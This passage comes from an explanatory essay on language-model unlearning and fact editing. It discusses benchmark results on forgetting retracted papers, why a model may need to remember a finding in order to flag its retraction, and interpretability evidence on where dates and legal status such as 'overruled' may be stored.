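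Llama's scores fell steeply on both sets, which looks more like real forgetting. But its MMLU score also fell from 65% to 51% in the run on set 1, which suggests that it lost much more than the retracted claims. Forgetting alone also can't explain its scores of 12.8% and 1.8% on set 2, because a model that knew nothing about the claims could guess half of the true-or-false questions correctly and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones with four options. To score so much lower, Llama must have avoided the correct answers or stopped answering in the required form.

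In examples from the benchmark's computer science papers, the trained models answered "false" to true statements, which Paul and colleagues count as successful forgetting. If a retracted paper's finding is sound, the same behaviour would replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. The retracted set is small, and the experiments included no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

Even perfect unlearning would not equip a model to handle a retraction. Suppose a doctor asks a model to check a draft that repeats a retracted finding without citing the paper. The model can warn the doctor if it remembers both the finding and the retraction, but if it has forgotten the finding, it cannot recognise it and may accept it as new information. Forgetting makes sense for private data or dangerous instructions, where the aim is to stop anyone from obtaining the content, but journals usually want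 a retracted paper to remain identifiable, with a notice attached. Training a model to handle retractions would therefore preserve its answer to "What did the paper report?" and teach it to answer "Did the journal retract it?" and "Can I cite it as support?"

### What edits reveal about where status is stored

A successful edit shows that changing a particular part of a model can change its answer, but not that the model had stored the original fact there. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites a later finding that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where restoring a hidden state recovers it.

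Work on dates also gives mixed evidence about where in the model they are processed. Restoring hidden states suggested that attention carries the date to the end of the prompt mainly around layers 10 to 15. But when Huang and colleagues blocked that route in layers 9 to 15 of an edited model, the model still gave both dated answers correctly about as often as before. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the rate from 74% to 23%. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) reports changing a model's answers about particular years by amplifying single attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention. This left the weights unchanged, so a model's answer can change without any change to its stored knowledge.

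A model might recall "overruled" when it reads a case's name, just as it recalls the year of the decision. An edit at the name could then add the status. Or the model might retrieve the old rule first and use later words, such as "today" or "in 2010", to decide whether the rule applies. An edit at the name would then probably confuse past and present law, as ROME does with dates. None of these experiments used "overruled" or "retracted" as the object of an edit, so they cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

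Researchers could start with well-known overruled cases, adding noise to either the case's name or the words that specify the time period, then restoring hidden states one at a time. Retracted findings would be harder to study this way, because a paraphrased finding may have no single token where researchers could look for the status or edit it.
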